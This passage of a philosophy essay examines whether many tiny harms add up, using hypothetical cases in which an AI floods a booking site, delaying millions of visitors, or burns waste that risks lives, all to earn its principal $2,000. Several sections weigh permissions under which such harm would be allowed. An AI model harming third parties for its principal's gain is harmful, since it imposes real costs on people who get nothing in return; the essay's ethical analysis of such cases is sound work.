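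Many people would call it generous to pay for the repair, but would object if the AI caused the delay. The arguments about whether losses add up apply to both cases, because they concern how large the losses are and who bears them. It is less clear that the principal may favour himself to the same extent in both. The right multiplier might be above 10 when he keeps what is his, but below 10 when he takes from others. Taurek thinks David may keep his drug, but does not think the five may take it from him.

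### Kagan's rich uncle

In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, Kagan objects that Scheffler's permission lets people do harm as well as allow it, because it depends only on how much others lose. The permission will apparently let a man kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. A multiplier small enough to forbid the killing would also require us to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, which most of us believe we need not do.

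If a life is worth $10 million, a person may keep $10,000 and let a stranger die only if *M* is at least 1,000. If *M* is 10, he may not kill his uncle for the inheritance, but he must give up any sum below $1 million to save one stranger.

The other limits have the same problem. If *K* is 1, the largest-cost limit forbids the man to kill his uncle but also requires him to pay $10,000 to save the stranger. If we raise *K* to 1,000 so that he need not pay, the limit also permits the killing. The relevance limit gives the same results as the total-cost limit here, because a death is easily large enough to count.

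The permission can also let a person kill two others to save his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even impartial consequentialism does not allow that.

### Scheffler's answers

Scheffler replies in "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", an essay in the revised edition of his book. He accepts that if his original permission lets a person allow a harm to avoid some cost, it also lets him inflict an equal harm to avoid an equal cost, other things being equal. But he argues that the costs are rarely equal. A person would have to give up much of his money to prevent deaths from famine in distant countries, but he loses almost nothing by not sending poisoned food there. A permission to ignore the famine therefore doesn't usually extend to poisoning its victims.

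In Kagan's example the costs look equal, since $10,000 is at stake in each case. Scheffler answers that money is only part of what matters to the agent. People generally find it harder to give up something they have than to go without something they never had. Killing a relative for the inheritance would also bring the nephew horror, self-loathing and the risk of prison, so he may well be better off without the money.

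This seems to favour people with no conscience, who would find the inheritance more rewarding. Scheffler replies that some penalties, such as prison, don't depend on the killer having a conscience, and that his lack of qualms doesn't show that the killing was good for him.

Even if this answer works for murder, it doesn't help much with Case A. Slowing down a booking site brings little risk of horror or prison, and the principal may never learn how his AI made the money. The point about giving things up does apply. Suppose it is twice as bad for him to give up $2,000 he already has as to miss out on $2,000. With *M* at 10, he may then let the visitors lose up to $40,000 in the Repair Case, but the AI may cost them no more than $20,000 in Case A. They lose $50,000 in each case, so the total-cost limit still doesn't permit him to favour himself in either.

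Scheffler also argues that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be far worse than one in which they rarely spent large sums on saving strangers. He admits that a permission applied to one act at a time can't easily take this into account, because no single killing has such terrible consequences. One could assess rules instead of acts, but he leaves open whether this would support an absolute ban on harming others for one's own benefit or only a rule of thumb.

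#### A permission that does not extend to harming

His other answer is to change the permission. On what he calls the no-harm version, people may give their own interests extra weight only if they do not harm anyone in pursuit of an outcome that is worse than the best available. This is weaker than a constraint, because it still allows them to harm someone when doing so has the best outcome.

Scheffler began with this version in his doctoral dissertation but gave it up because he thought it was unstable. If it is worse to cause a loss for one's own benefit than to allow the same loss for the same benefit, then causing losses would seem to be generally worse than allowing them. That would also support an ordinary constraint, and Scheffler doubts that constraints have a good rationale.

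Scheffler later decided that one could accept the no-harm version of the permission without accepting constraints against harming. Rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and they fit our ordinary ideas about responsibility. If we are going to permit some acts that fall short of the best, these advantages are a reason to permit failures to help and not harmful acts, but they are no reason to forbid a harmful act that has the best outcome. This shows that the no-harm version is coherent, though Scheffler does not claim to have proved it correct. He also refuses to rest it on its intuitive appeal, because constraints are intuitively appealing too.

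Suppose a one-second delay is a harm, and the AI can only act or do nothing. On the no-harm version, it may delay the visitors only if they lose no more in total than the principal gains. This is the total-cost limit with a multiplier of 1, and it allows the AI to delay 400,000 people. The principal may still use a larger multiplier when he merely fails to help. If *M* is 25, he may refuse to pay for the repair, but his AI must not cause the same delay, which matches the difference many people see between the two cases.

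The no-harm version becomes much stricter when there are more options. Scheffler imagines Edward, who has three. The one he likes best harms nobody but has the worst results. Another has better results but harms someone. The third has the best results and harms nobody, but requires an extraordinary sacrifice from him. Edward may do what he likes best or make the sacrifice, but he may not choose the harmful option, even though it has better results than the one he likes best.

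People with savings are usually in Edward's position, because they could do more good by giving the money away. The no-harm version therefore implies that, unless the principal gives his savings away, his AI may not delay even one person for one second to gain him $2,000, and he may not drive to the cinema if another driver has to wait while he pulls out. A defender of the no-harm version can avoid these results only by denying that such short delays are harms of the relevant kind.

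### Can a cost to oneself justify harming others?

Someone who believes in constraints still has to decide whether a cost to the person acting can ever outweigh them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think such a cost can weigh against all duties not to harm, some think it can weigh against only some of them, and others think it can weigh against none.

If a permission to favour oneself weighs against all moral reasons, including those against harming, harming can still be harder to justify than failing to help. Suppose that a person may intentionally kill someone only to save at least 100 strangers, and that his permission to save himself is as strong as his duty to save ten people. He may then never kill just to save himself. But he might be allowed to kill to save 90 people if he is one of them, because his permission would count as much as saving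 ten more.

Victor Tadros and Helen Frowe think a benefit to the agent in particular can never make killing permissible. If they also think he may save himself rather than two strangers, they have to explain why the cost to him matters there but not when avoiding it would require killing.

Jonathan Quong and Frances Kamm let costs to oneself weigh against some duties not to harm. Many people think you may kill an innocent man who is falling towards you and will otherwise crush you. Far fewer think you may throw an innocent person in front of a runaway trolley to save yourself. One explanation is that costs to oneself can justify harming people as a side effect but not as a means, though this doesn't fit the falling man, whose death you intend. It better fits an example in Lazar's *Accommodating Options*, where a person can stop an attacker only with a grenade that will probably injure an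 innocent bystander. Lazar thinks the defender's life must count in judging whether the injury is proportionate, although this doesn't mean it counts for more than anyone else's.

To apply these positions to Case A, suppose that imposing a cost is five times as bad as failing to prevent it. If the principal may give his own interests ten times the usual weight, the AI may impose costs of up to $4,000 for his $2,000 gain. If he may not give them any extra weight, it may impose only $400.

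The visitors' delay is a side effect, because the principal would gain just as much if nobody had to wait. It would be a means if the AI slowed the visitors down so it could book ahead of them. The table shows how many people the AI may delay under the total-cost limit.

| What costs to oneself can weigh against | The delay is a side effect (Case A) | The delay is a means |
|---|---|---|
| All duties not to harm | 800,000 people | 800,000 people |
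| No duty not to harm | 80,000 people | 80,000 people |
| Only duties not to harm as a side effect | 800,000 people | 80,000 people |

On every row, the AI may not delay 10 million people, but these figures depend on adding up the costs. The other two limits still permit the delay. A visitor's loss would reach even the relevance limit's $20 threshold only if imposing a delay were at least 4,000 times as bad as failing to prevent one. A constraint that only gives imposed costs more weight therefore makes the total-cost limit stricter without reducing the disagreement between the three limits.

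### Does one second infringe anyone's claim?

If each visitor had a right not to wait that a gain of $2,000 could not override, a constraint could rule out Case A without adding up the visitors' waits. In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel explains why such a strong right is implausible. He discusses theories on which people own themselves and have powerful rights against any interference with what they own. If every interference, however small, infringes such a right and is equally serious, nobody may light a fire whose smoke might slightly irritate a stranger's skin unless everyone affected consents. It would also be wrong to fly a plane with a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing onto somebody, or to throw a stick for a dog.

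#### A lower limit

One solution is that very small effects do not infringe anyone's rights. Sobel credits Robert Nozick with the reply that people who believe in natural rights usually think stealing even a penny or a pin violates a person's rights. If they accept no lower limit for theft, they have no principled way to set one for small risks. A lower limit is also easy to exploit. An AI could take half a cent from each of 10 million bank accounts and collect $50,000 without infringing anybody's rights, which is very hard to believe.

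Perhaps lost time is different from lost money. A person who joins a queue delays everyone behind her, sometimes by several minutes, without wronging any of them, whereas a stranger who holds someone by the sleeve for one second wrongs him slightly. So a visitor might have no claim against waiting for other people's requests, however long it takes. If the AI infringes no claims, Case A is morally like the Repair Case, and we still have to choose among the three limits.

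#### Tiny wrongs

Sobel prefers to say that small interferences do infringe rights but need less justification. A person may use someone else's tennis racket without asking if that is the only way to save a life, but may not take someone else's kidney to do so. This view is more plausible than a lower limit on what counts as an infringement, because it explains why stealing a penny is wrong but not very wrong.

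On this view, every visitor in Case A has a small complaint. Suppose that an infringement is permissible only if it does ten times as much good as harm. If we consider each visitor separately, the AI needs a gain of 5 cents to justify the delay, and the principal's $2,000 is far more than enough. But if the harms add up, it needs a gain of $500,000 to justify delaying all 10 million visitors. We can't decide between these calculations just by treating the delays as tiny wrongs.

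#### Paying compensation

Nozick's own solution, as Sobel interprets it, lets people interfere with what others own if they compensate the owners enough to leave them no worse off. Sobel thinks this is inadequate as a general theory of rights. Applied here, it would require the principal to compensate the 10 million visitors, but he could afford to compensate at most 400,000 of them out of his gain.

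Each visitor asks only for her own half-cent, but the principal has to pay them all. This conclusion doesn't depend on combining the visitors' complaints, so a defender of the largest-cost limit can't avoid it by insisting that people may object only on their own behalf. He has to say that the principal owes the visitors nothing. That is easy to believe about any one visitor, because sending her half a cent would cost more than half a cent, but the cost of sending the money doesn't show that the principal owes her nothing.

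### Is mutual benefit a justification?

Nobody pays compensation for the small delays and dangers of ordinary life, and a plausible view must explain why most of them are permissible. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who writes about risk, suggests that people have a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, but that a risk may be acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice that benefits them. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each also benefits from being allowed to drive.

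The same reasoning can justify imposing small costs that are certain. Suppose that when an ordinary visitor uses the booking site, she delays each of the other 10 million visitors by a ten-millionth of a second, or one second in total. Their visits also delay her by a total of one second, and in return she gets to use the site. She has no good reason to object to this arrangement, even though nobody asked her to agree to it.

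In Case A, however, the principal delays the visitors by a total of 10 million seconds, while they delay him by about one second. The visitors get nothing in return for the extra delay. He can't defend himself by comparing people one at a time, because he delays each visitor by a whole second and each visitor delays him by only a ten-millionth of a second. Offering everyone the same permission would not make the arrangement fair if most visitors had no AI that could use it. Mutual benefit justifies the principal's ordinary bookings, but not the flood of requests that earns him $2,000.

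### Thomson on gains and claims

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) asks how much good an act must do before it may infringe someone's claim. She starts with her Tradeoff Idea, which she warns is too simple. Under this principle, infringing a claim is permissible if and only if it would be sufficiently better for those it benefits than respecting the claim would be for the claim holder. The worse the infringement would be for the claim holder, the more good it must do.

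A person may therefore kick someone in the shin, causing a bruise and brief pain, if this would save four lives. But a surgeon may not kill a young man and use his organs to save five patients. Thomson thinks small claims are still claims, so trimming people's fingernails wrongs them unless they gave permission or there is some other justification.

The Tradeoff Idea does not settle whether the gains of different people can be added together. A person-by-person test would require at least one person's gain to be large enough to justify the infringement by itself. The kick passes this test, since saving a single life would justify a bruise. The surgeon fails it, because none of the five patients would gain more than the young man would lose. The test would also forbid hurting one person badly to give millions of others a small benefit each.

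In Case A only the principal gains, so there are no gains to add up. The act easily passes the test if we compare his gain with one visitor's loss at a time, but every comparison uses the same $2,000. If we instead divide the $2,000 among the infringements it is supposed to justify, each half-cent loss brings him only a fiftieth of a cent, and the act fails the test for every visitor.

Refusing to add up gains protects a person's claim from being overridden because many people each want something small from him. In Case A, the visitors have the claims, so comparing them with the principal one at a time protects the person who infringes those claims.

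Thomson does take account of the number of claims when people's claims conflict. If a driver's brakes fail and she must kill either Lewis or Michael, she may toss a coin. But if she must choose between infringing different numbers of equally strong claims, Thomson thinks she should presumably infringe the fewest.

Case A does not involve a conflict of this kind, because the principal has no claim to the $2,000. Thomson argues that even the surgeon's dying patients have no claim against him to save their lives. If one of them had such a claim, it would be as strong as the young man's claim not to be killed, and the surgeon could toss a coin to decide between them. It would be strange if the AI had to count the visitors when choosing which of two groups to delay, but could ignore their number when nobody on the other side had a claim.

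## What if many people do the same, or one person does it many times?

In every version of Case A so far, one principal acts once and each visitor loses a single second. If other people's AIs did the same on the same site, each visitor would lose a second to each one. A visitor could then object to the whole practice based only on the time she herself loses.

*Intrapersonal aggregation* means adding up the effects of many acts on the same person. People who refuse to add up losses across different people have no reason to refuse this, since one person bears the total. Scanlon quotes an example of Parfit's about the pollution of air, food and water. One polluting act may cost each other person less than ten cents, or shorten each life by less than a minute, which seems not to matter. But when many people pollute, these effects add up within each person's life.

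### The Harmless Torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim, already in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot notice the effect of any one turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks that each of these Harmless Torturers acts just as wrongly as he used to.

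The largest-cost limit has trouble with this case if we apply it to one press at a time. Suppose each torturer enjoys pressing the button slightly more than any one victim minds the extra turn of the switch. If *K* is 1, the limit permits every press, and a thousand people end the day in severe pain.

Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that each of them adds a little to the pain of a thousand people and so causes a great deal of suffering in total. This is the total-cost view, and it requires that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, which Parfit believes is possible. In a later talk, he compares such pain to the hour hand of a clock, which moves too slowly for us to see.

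The other explanation is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group whose members together inflict severe pain. Parfit prefers to rely on this one because it is less controversial. A defender of the largest-cost limit can accept it too, because each victim is in severe pain and we don't need to add one victim's pain to another's.

### If everyone may act

Below we calculate how many such acts each person could accept. The calculation is our own, not Parfit's or Scanlon's. Suppose *N* people use the booking site and each can act once, gaining *b* and costing each of the others *c*. We compare a permission that everyone uses with a ban that everyone obeys.

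1. Under the permission, each person gains *b* from his own act.
2. Each person also loses *c* to each of the other *N* − 1 people, which comes to (*N* − 1) × *c*.
3. So each person is worse off under the permission, and has reason to reject it, when (*N* − 1) × *c* is more than *b*.
4. But (*N* − 1) × *c* is also the total that one act costs everyone else. Each person therefore has reason to reject the permission exactly when the total cost of a single act is more than the gain from it.

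This is the total-cost limit with a multiplier of 1, reached without adding different people's losses together. The argument works because, when everyone acts the same way, the total cost each person imposes on others equals the total cost that person bears from others' acts.

Case A has 10,000,001 people, including the principal. If they all acted, each would gain $2,000 and wait for 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. That time is worth $50,000, so each person would end up $48,000 worse off. Although it is doubtful whether a single second is worth 1/3,600 of an hour, losing 116 days is clearly not trivial.

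The multiplier is 1 because the same person bears the losses and receives the gain. A permission to put his own gain before other people's losses gives him no reason to count that gain ten times as heavily as his own losses.

In Parfit's Commuter's Dilemma, each commuter can save time by driving instead of taking the bus, but the extra traffic delays a thousand others by two seconds each. Parfit doesn't say how much time a driver saves, so this example assumes ten minutes. The others lose about 33 minutes in total, or 3.3 times the gain, so the total-cost limit with *M* at 10 permits each commuter to drive. The largest-cost limit also permits it, because each of the others loses only two seconds. So does the relevance limit with *r* at 1/100, which counts only delays of at least six seconds. But if all 1,001 commuters drive, each saves ten minutes and loses about 33. With the numbers used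 so far, all three limits therefore permit everyone to drive, even though this leaves every commuter worse off than if they had all taken the bus.

Parfit thinks ordinary morality is poorly suited to such cases because it developed in small communities, where nobody could do great total harm without seriously affecting at least one person. He points out that we would think it wrong to leave a car's exhaust filter unrepaired to save money if one other person then had to breathe badly polluted air. But many people see nothing wrong with leaving it unrepaired when the pollution spreads thinly over a city.

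The derivation assumes that everyone gains the same amount. If a few people could each gain more than $50,000 by acting, they would do better under the permission, so not everybody would have reason to reject it. The derivation also assumes that the gain stays the same however many people act. On a real booking site, an AI that sends a flood of requests would probably gain little once everyone else's AI did the same, which makes the permission even less attractive.

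### When only some people act

If the principal is the only person who can act, the permission costs each visitor half a cent, and nobody has a reason under the derivation to reject the permission. If *m* people act, everyone who doesn't act loses *m* × *c*. At half a cent per act, that loss reaches $2,000 when 400,000 people act.

In the table, the three limits apply to all the acts together. Each person who acts gains $2,000, and everyone else bears the combined loss.

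| People who act | Loss to each person who does not | Total-cost limit (*M* = 10) | Largest-cost limit (*K* = 1) | Relevance limit (*M* = 10, *r* = 1/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a cent | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| 3,000 | $15 | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| 4,000 | $20 | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| 400,000 | $2,000 | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| 1,000,000 | $5,000 | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

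The total loss is 25 times the total gain in every row, so the total-cost limit always forbids the acts. Under the other two limits, what the principal may do depends on how many other people are doing it. That is not absurd in itself, since it may be fine to walk across a lawn that few people cross but wrong when so many cross it that the grass is dying. But it means that the largest-cost limit, unlike the total-cost limit, needs a rule for whose acts to count together.

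#### The lone actor

Parfit describes someone in the lone principal's position. One morning only one torturer turns up for work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as after 500 turns of the switch. This Single Torturer presses the button once, knowing that no victim will notice the difference and nobody else will add to it. Parfit is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree and does not find their view implausible.

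If the Single Torturer does nothing wrong, we can't object that each Harmless Torturer causes a large total amount of suffering, because the Single Torturer causes just as much. This is why Parfit prefers to appeal to what groups do together. But the usual excuse for the Single Torturer is that nobody will notice what he does. That excuse fits Case A less well, since some visitors may notice a one-second wait and, by stipulation, every visitor loses something.

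#### Taking turns

A defender of the largest-cost limit might try to restrict how many people act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a lawn that will survive if at least 90 per cent of people keep off it. If a principle let only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, other people could object that it disrespected them, even if the principle they preferred would let nobody walk there.

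Taking turns brings back the original problem. Suppose that 400,000 people may act each year, so that nobody loses more than $2,000 a year. After about 25 years everyone has had a turn, and each person has gained $2,000 once and lost about $50,000 in total. Sharing the permission fairly therefore leaves everyone worse off, while sharing it unfairly means that most people bear the losses without ever getting a turn. The permission avoids both problems only if the opportunity arises a few times at most.

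### Can a series of acts condemn a single one?

Perhaps a principal isn't exempt just because they act alone. In his talk, Parfit imagines a million people who can each give either one extra year of life to one person or one extra minute to each of a million people. Most of us would choose the year, though a year is only about half a million minutes. If they all choose the minutes, each recipient gets a million minutes, or almost two years, compared with only one year if they all choose the year and each picks a different person.

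We can turn this into an argument about a single act. Imagine that the 10,000,001 people in Case A act one after another. If no act made the outcome worse, the final outcome would be no worse than the initial outcome, assuming that "at least as good as" is transitive. But everyone ends up $48,000 worse off, so at least one act must have made the outcome worse. Since every act brings the same gain and the same losses, it seems that they all did, including the first act.

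The argument depends on whether the acts are independent. One contributor to *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012), a discussion on a philosophy blog, says that the effect of a second dose of a painkiller depends on whether the patient has already taken a first. But the value of sparing Bob a year of pain, when that means a minute of pain for each of a million others, doesn't seem to depend on whether anyone has done the same for Jim.

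A defender of the largest-cost limit can agree that the effects are independent and still deny that the acts are morally alike. Someone who has lost one second has almost nothing to complain about, while someone who has already lost 100 days has a serious complaint about losing any more. On this view, the early acts may not make things worse, but the later ones do. It is hard to explain, though, why the same half-cent should matter so much more at the end, unless losing a second really does affect the visitors more when they have already lost millions.

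Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the lone principal makes the outcome worse, which a permission to favour oneself allows within limits. The argument therefore supports adding up small losses when we rank outcomes, but it does not show that the multiplier must be 1. Someone who accepts it could still allow a lone principal to impose losses ten times as large as his gain, even though it would be bad if everyone used that permission.

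### Should we imagine that everyone acts?

The derivation assumes that everyone uses the permission. We could instead count only the people who will actually use it, who may be very few. Scanlon's version of contractualism concerns principles for the "general regulation of behaviour", so it seems to favour considering what would happen if everyone accepted the permission.

Everyone accepting a permission is still different from everyone acting on it. Scanlon's example is driving through Harvard Square at 5 a.m. every Wednesday. There would be chaos if everyone tried to do it, but it is not wrong. Everyone can accept that convenience or amusement is a good enough reason to do it without causing a problem, because most people don't want to be there at that hour. General acceptance of the permission in Case A would be different, because almost anyone with a suitable AI would like $2,000.

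#### Murphy's criticism

In *Nonlegislative Justification*, Murphy (2021) argues that we shouldn't judge acts by imagining that people generally accept some rule. Real legislators may consider what will happen when most people follow a rule, because states enforce laws and people mostly obey them, but moral philosophers have no such power. Suppose somebody works out the best possible zoning code for New York, and it is stricter than the actual one. Murphy thinks it would be mad for him to tell his neighbours that their legal home improvements are morally prohibited.

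Murphy thinks the common question "What if everyone did that?" is a good objection only to things most people are not doing. If a child wants to throw paper out of a car window, we can reply that it is unfair to enjoy a clean street without helping to keep it clean, but we can't say this if the street is already full of everyone's litter.

He also doubts that we could choose a suitable level of acceptance to imagine. Some philosophers who judge acts by ideal rules assume that 90 per cent of people accept the rules. But rules that work well at 90 per cent may be pointless or harmful at 60 per cent, and their effects also depend on what the remaining people do. If 10 per cent of the people in Case A ignored a ban and acted once each, they would cost everyone else $5,000. If they acted ten times each, the cost would be $50,000, the same as if everyone acted once without a ban.

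Murphy thinks a justification should instead appeal to the reasons people have in cases and circumstances like these. This is persuasive when the principal is alone. If nobody else will ever act, it is hard to see why he should give up $2,000 because of what would happen if 10 million people acted. But if many people are in fact acting, the visitors are already losing thousands of dollars each, so we don't have to imagine the loss. Many principals might also use copies of the same AI model, in which case a principal would rarely be acting alone.

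Murphy's approach has more trouble explaining why any particular one of those people acts wrongly. Each could say that he takes only half a cent from each visitor. Parfit's principle about groups answers this without imagining general acceptance, because it applies to a person only when he knows that enough others will act the same way. But it requires us to decide which acts belong to the group. Petersson, writing about Parfit's argument, observes that the difference an act makes by itself can't settle this. The act must belong either because of its relation to the other acts or because it contributes to the harm in some other way. If one AI slows down a booking site, another a map service and a third a bank, the same person may lose a second to each. She has as much reason to mind the total as if all the delays came from one site, although the people responsible may have nothing else in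 common.

### Breaking a norm, or failing to help establish one

In his 2025 paper, Scanlon accepts that "What if everyone did that?" presupposes that most people refrain from doing it, and credits Murphy with the point. He also admits he had overlooked how often small harms of this kind involve conventions. He now thinks such acts are wrong mainly because they break norms that people need and generally follow.

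Scanlon relies on what he calls the Principle of Established Practices. If a practice is needed to avoid something that each of us has strong reason not to want, and people widely accept one that isn't unfair or unnecessarily burdensome, then it is wrong not to comply with it. Someone who breaks an established norm against damaging the ozone layer usually does only trivial damage, and Scanlon doesn't think this damage makes the act wrong. The norm is justified because many people acting this way would together harm each person, and the single act is wrong because it breaks the norm.

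Case A breaks no law or promise, but it might break an informal norm. If the site's users generally send only as many requests as they need, because they know what would happen if they didn't, the principal acts wrongly even if he is the only one who breaks the norm. His act burdens each visitor so little only because the others hold back.

Our derivation also suggests that the norm should permit an act when its total cost is no more than the gain and forbid it otherwise, because that norm is best for each person if everyone is in the same position. A person who follows it must therefore consider the total cost of his act, even though the norm is justified by what each individual would lose without it. The norm lets the AI delay 400,000 people by one second for a gain of $2,000.

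#### When there is no norm

If people need a norm and don't have one, Scanlon thinks each person should help establish one. For example, users of a booking site could limit the number of requests per person, form a queue or charge heavy users a fee. In Scanlon's view, someone who quietly follows one of these schemes while everyone else ignores it does no better than someone who does nothing. He thinks she should at least tell others that she thinks a norm is needed and that she is willing to follow it. Even when there is only one obvious solution, he thinks complying in secret is not enough.

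The duty doesn't require a specific amount of effort or expense. Scanlon suggests that, at a minimum, it is wrong to give no weight to reasons for getting needed norms accepted.

This leaves it unclear whether the principal may take the $2,000 in the meantime. It would be strange if his AI could keep flooding the site as long as he campaigned for a rule against it. But if everyone else keeps acting, giving up his own gain saves each visitor only half a cent out of $50,000. The total-cost limit gives a definite answer, because his act costs other people $50,000 in total whether or not they are also losing time to everyone else.

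The act is easier to justify if only one principal does it, and only once. Nobody has a strong reason to avoid losing half a cent once, so no norm against it is needed, and Scanlon's two explanations give no reason to forbid it. If the act is wrong, it must be because of the total loss or because it imposes costs on people who get nothing in return.

### One person, many acts

Now suppose that only the principal acts, but his AI repeats the act 10,000 times. Each visitor loses 10,000 seconds, almost three hours, worth $50. This differs from 10,000 people acting once each because the principal has also gained $20 million, so his gain is still 400,000 times each visitor's loss.

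| | Each visitor loses | Largest gain to any one person | Gain divided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person acts once | Half a cent | $2,000 | 400,000 |
| 10,000 people act once each | $50 | $2,000 | 40 |
| One person acts 10,000 times | $50 | $20 million | 400,000 |

When many people act, each victim's losses add up while the gains go to different people, but when one person repeats the act, his gains add up too. If his gains and each victim's losses grow in proportion, the largest-cost limit never forbids him to continue. The total-cost limit forbids both one act and 10,000 acts, since the total loss is 25 times the gain in each case. With *r* at 1/100, the relevance limit permits both, because a loss would have to reach $200,000 to count against a gain of $20 million.

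So a visitor who has lost $50 has a stronger objection if the money went to 10,000 people than if it all went to one. She may well find this backwards, because her loss is the same in both cases and the only difference for her is that in the second case one man is very rich.

In practice gains and losses won't stay exactly in proportion. An extra $2,000 does less for the principal after he has made $20 million, while a visitor who loses hours may have to give up something she had planned. These changes weaken his case only slowly, because he starts with a gain 400,000 times as large as each loss.

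#### One at a time, as a policy or over a life?

The ratio of the largest individual loss to the gain also changes when different acts burden different people. In Case C the principal gains $2,000 and one other person loses $3,000, which the largest-cost limit with *K* at 1 forbids. Suppose he does this twice, to two different people. If we judge the two acts together, he gains $4,000 and nobody loses more than $3,000, so the limit permits them. He could then adopt a policy of doing to one person after another what he may not do once. The total-cost limit avoids this result, because the total loss is one and a half times the total gain however we group the acts.

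A defender of the largest-cost limit could reply that a victim's complaint should be weighed only against gains from acts that burden her. The first victim loses $3,000 so that the principal can gain $2,000, and what he gains at the second victim's expense doesn't help to justify her loss. This reply fits the idea of comparing one person with one other, but it isn't quite enough. The principal could first earn $2 million by delaying her and everyone else by 1,000 seconds, which also burdens her, and then use that gain to justify taking $3,000 from her for an extra $2,000.

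The better rule is that each act must be permissible alone, and all the acts affecting one person must be permissible together. If costs and gains simply add up, the second test changes nothing, because acts that pass individually will also pass together. The second test matters when losses get worse as they accumulate, or when we count each separate effect as nothing. Parfit's original torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times, and no single turn makes a noticeable difference. If pain can't become worse by an amount too small to notice, each turn passes the first test, but the thousand turns together cause severe pain and fail the second.

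#### When giving things up is the repeated act

One person's sacrifices can also add up, which Scanlon calls intrapersonal aggregation on the side of agents. Helping a stranger once may not matter much to somebody, but a principle that requires him to help again and again can take over his life. Scanlon imagines a person who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. The burden of repeated rescues might not be enough to permit him to walk on when a child is drowning, but it is a reason for other people to put up a fence or pay for a lifeguard.

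Murphy refuses to consider what would happen if everyone accepted a principle, but does count the burden on one person who follows it repeatedly. Anyone who accepts a principle for one case must be ready to follow it when similar cases arise, so the objection to imagining general acceptance doesn't apply to a person's own future acts.

The self-favouring permission depends greatly on whether we count each sacrifice separately or add up all the sacrifices in a person's life. Suppose a gift of $5,000 saves a life worth $10 million. If we apply the largest-cost limit with *K* at 1 to each gift separately, a person must always make the next one, however many he has already made. If we count everything he has given, he may stop at $10 million, after saving 2,000 people. Murphy doubts that a comparison of burdens can justify letting him stop even then, unless the limit on lifetime sacrifice is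 very high, because the next person in need still has a life to lose. The total-cost limit doesn't let him stop either, because 2,000 gifts save 2,000 lives, so the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same.

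## What if the small cost is a small risk of serious harm?

Every visitor in Case A is certain to lose one second, and nobody loses more. Traffic and air pollution, by contrast, leave most people unharmed on any given day but kill a few, and nobody can predict who they will be.

In Case D, the AI can save its principal $2,000 by burning some industrial waste in the open instead of paying for its treatment. The smoke gives each of 10 million people in a nearby city a one-in-10-million risk of death and has no other effect. Each person's risk is about the same as the risk from one car trip in the United States, where there is roughly one fatal injury per ten million trips, according to *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024).

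On average, the smoke kills one person. If the risks are independent of one another, the chance that nobody dies is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.37,

so there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one death. With a life worth $10 million, each person's risk costs $1 and the total is $10 million, or 5,000 times the principal's gain.

### Two meanings of "largest cost"

Nobody in the city bears an expected cost of more than $1. But we could also take each possible outcome, find the largest loss that anyone suffers in it, and average those losses over all the outcomes. There is a 63 per cent chance that the largest loss is a life, so the average is about $6.3 million. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on choosing sites for facilities fairly, writes the two quantities as

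max E[*c*] and E[max *c*],

where *c* is the cost to a person, "max" picks out the person with the highest cost, and E is the expected value. In Case A both are half a cent, since nobody's loss is uncertain. In Case D one is more than six million times the other.

The total-cost limit avoids this ambiguity, because the expected total is the sum of the expected costs whether or not the risks are independent. Anyone who prefers the largest-cost limit has to choose between the two meanings, and contractualists disagree about which to choose. On the *ex ante* view, a person's complaint depends on the risk she faces beforehand, so each resident's complaint in Case D is tiny. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the harm she ends up suffering, so anyone who dies has a very serious complaint.

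### The ex ante answer

Aaron James and Johann Frick both defend ex ante views. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) uses this approach to explain why governments may vaccinate people even when a vaccine will kill some of them. Suppose 100 million children will catch a serious but non-fatal disease unless they are vaccinated, and the vaccine gives each child a one-in-a-million risk of death. About 100 children will die from the vaccine, but it is still worth the risk for every child.

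Frick builds the case one child at a time. Clearly, we should vaccinate a single child if the vaccine is in that child's interests. A second child in the same position doesn't compete with the first, so we should vaccinate both, and the same holds for each child we add. An opponent has to say that the programme becomes wrong once enough children have joined, although it is just as good for each of them as it was for the first.

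This argument doesn't justify Case D, since the residents get nothing in return for their risk. But if we measure their complaints the same way, each complaint is worth $1 against a gain of $2,000, so the largest-cost limit permits the act.

#### Known victims and unknown ones

The ex ante view gives too much protection to people whose losses are certain. Suppose the AI could instead bury the waste, which would save the principal the same amount and cost one farmer $2. The farmer then has a stronger complaint than anyone in the city. If we compare complaints one at a time, the AI should burn the waste, though this will probably kill somebody.

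Francis gives a similar example in which we can save either Ted, who is otherwise certain to die, or 800 people who will be picked at random from 8 million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, so on the ex ante view we should save Ted. Francis then supposes that a random draw will kill a trillion out of a quintillion people. Each person faces a one-in-a-million risk, and the ex ante view apparently implies that we should save Ted's left hand rather than the trillion people.

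Frick accepts that morality can't consist only of complaints. He thinks we also have reasons to make people's lives go better, and that these can require us to save the 800. Francis replies that these extra reasons would have to let many deaths count together against one death without letting many headaches do so. A theory that explained how would already be a theory of limited aggregation under risk, and we would no longer need the ex ante complaints. This doesn't refute Frick, because morality might have two parts, but his ex ante principle alone can't settle whether Case D is permissible.

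### The ex post answer

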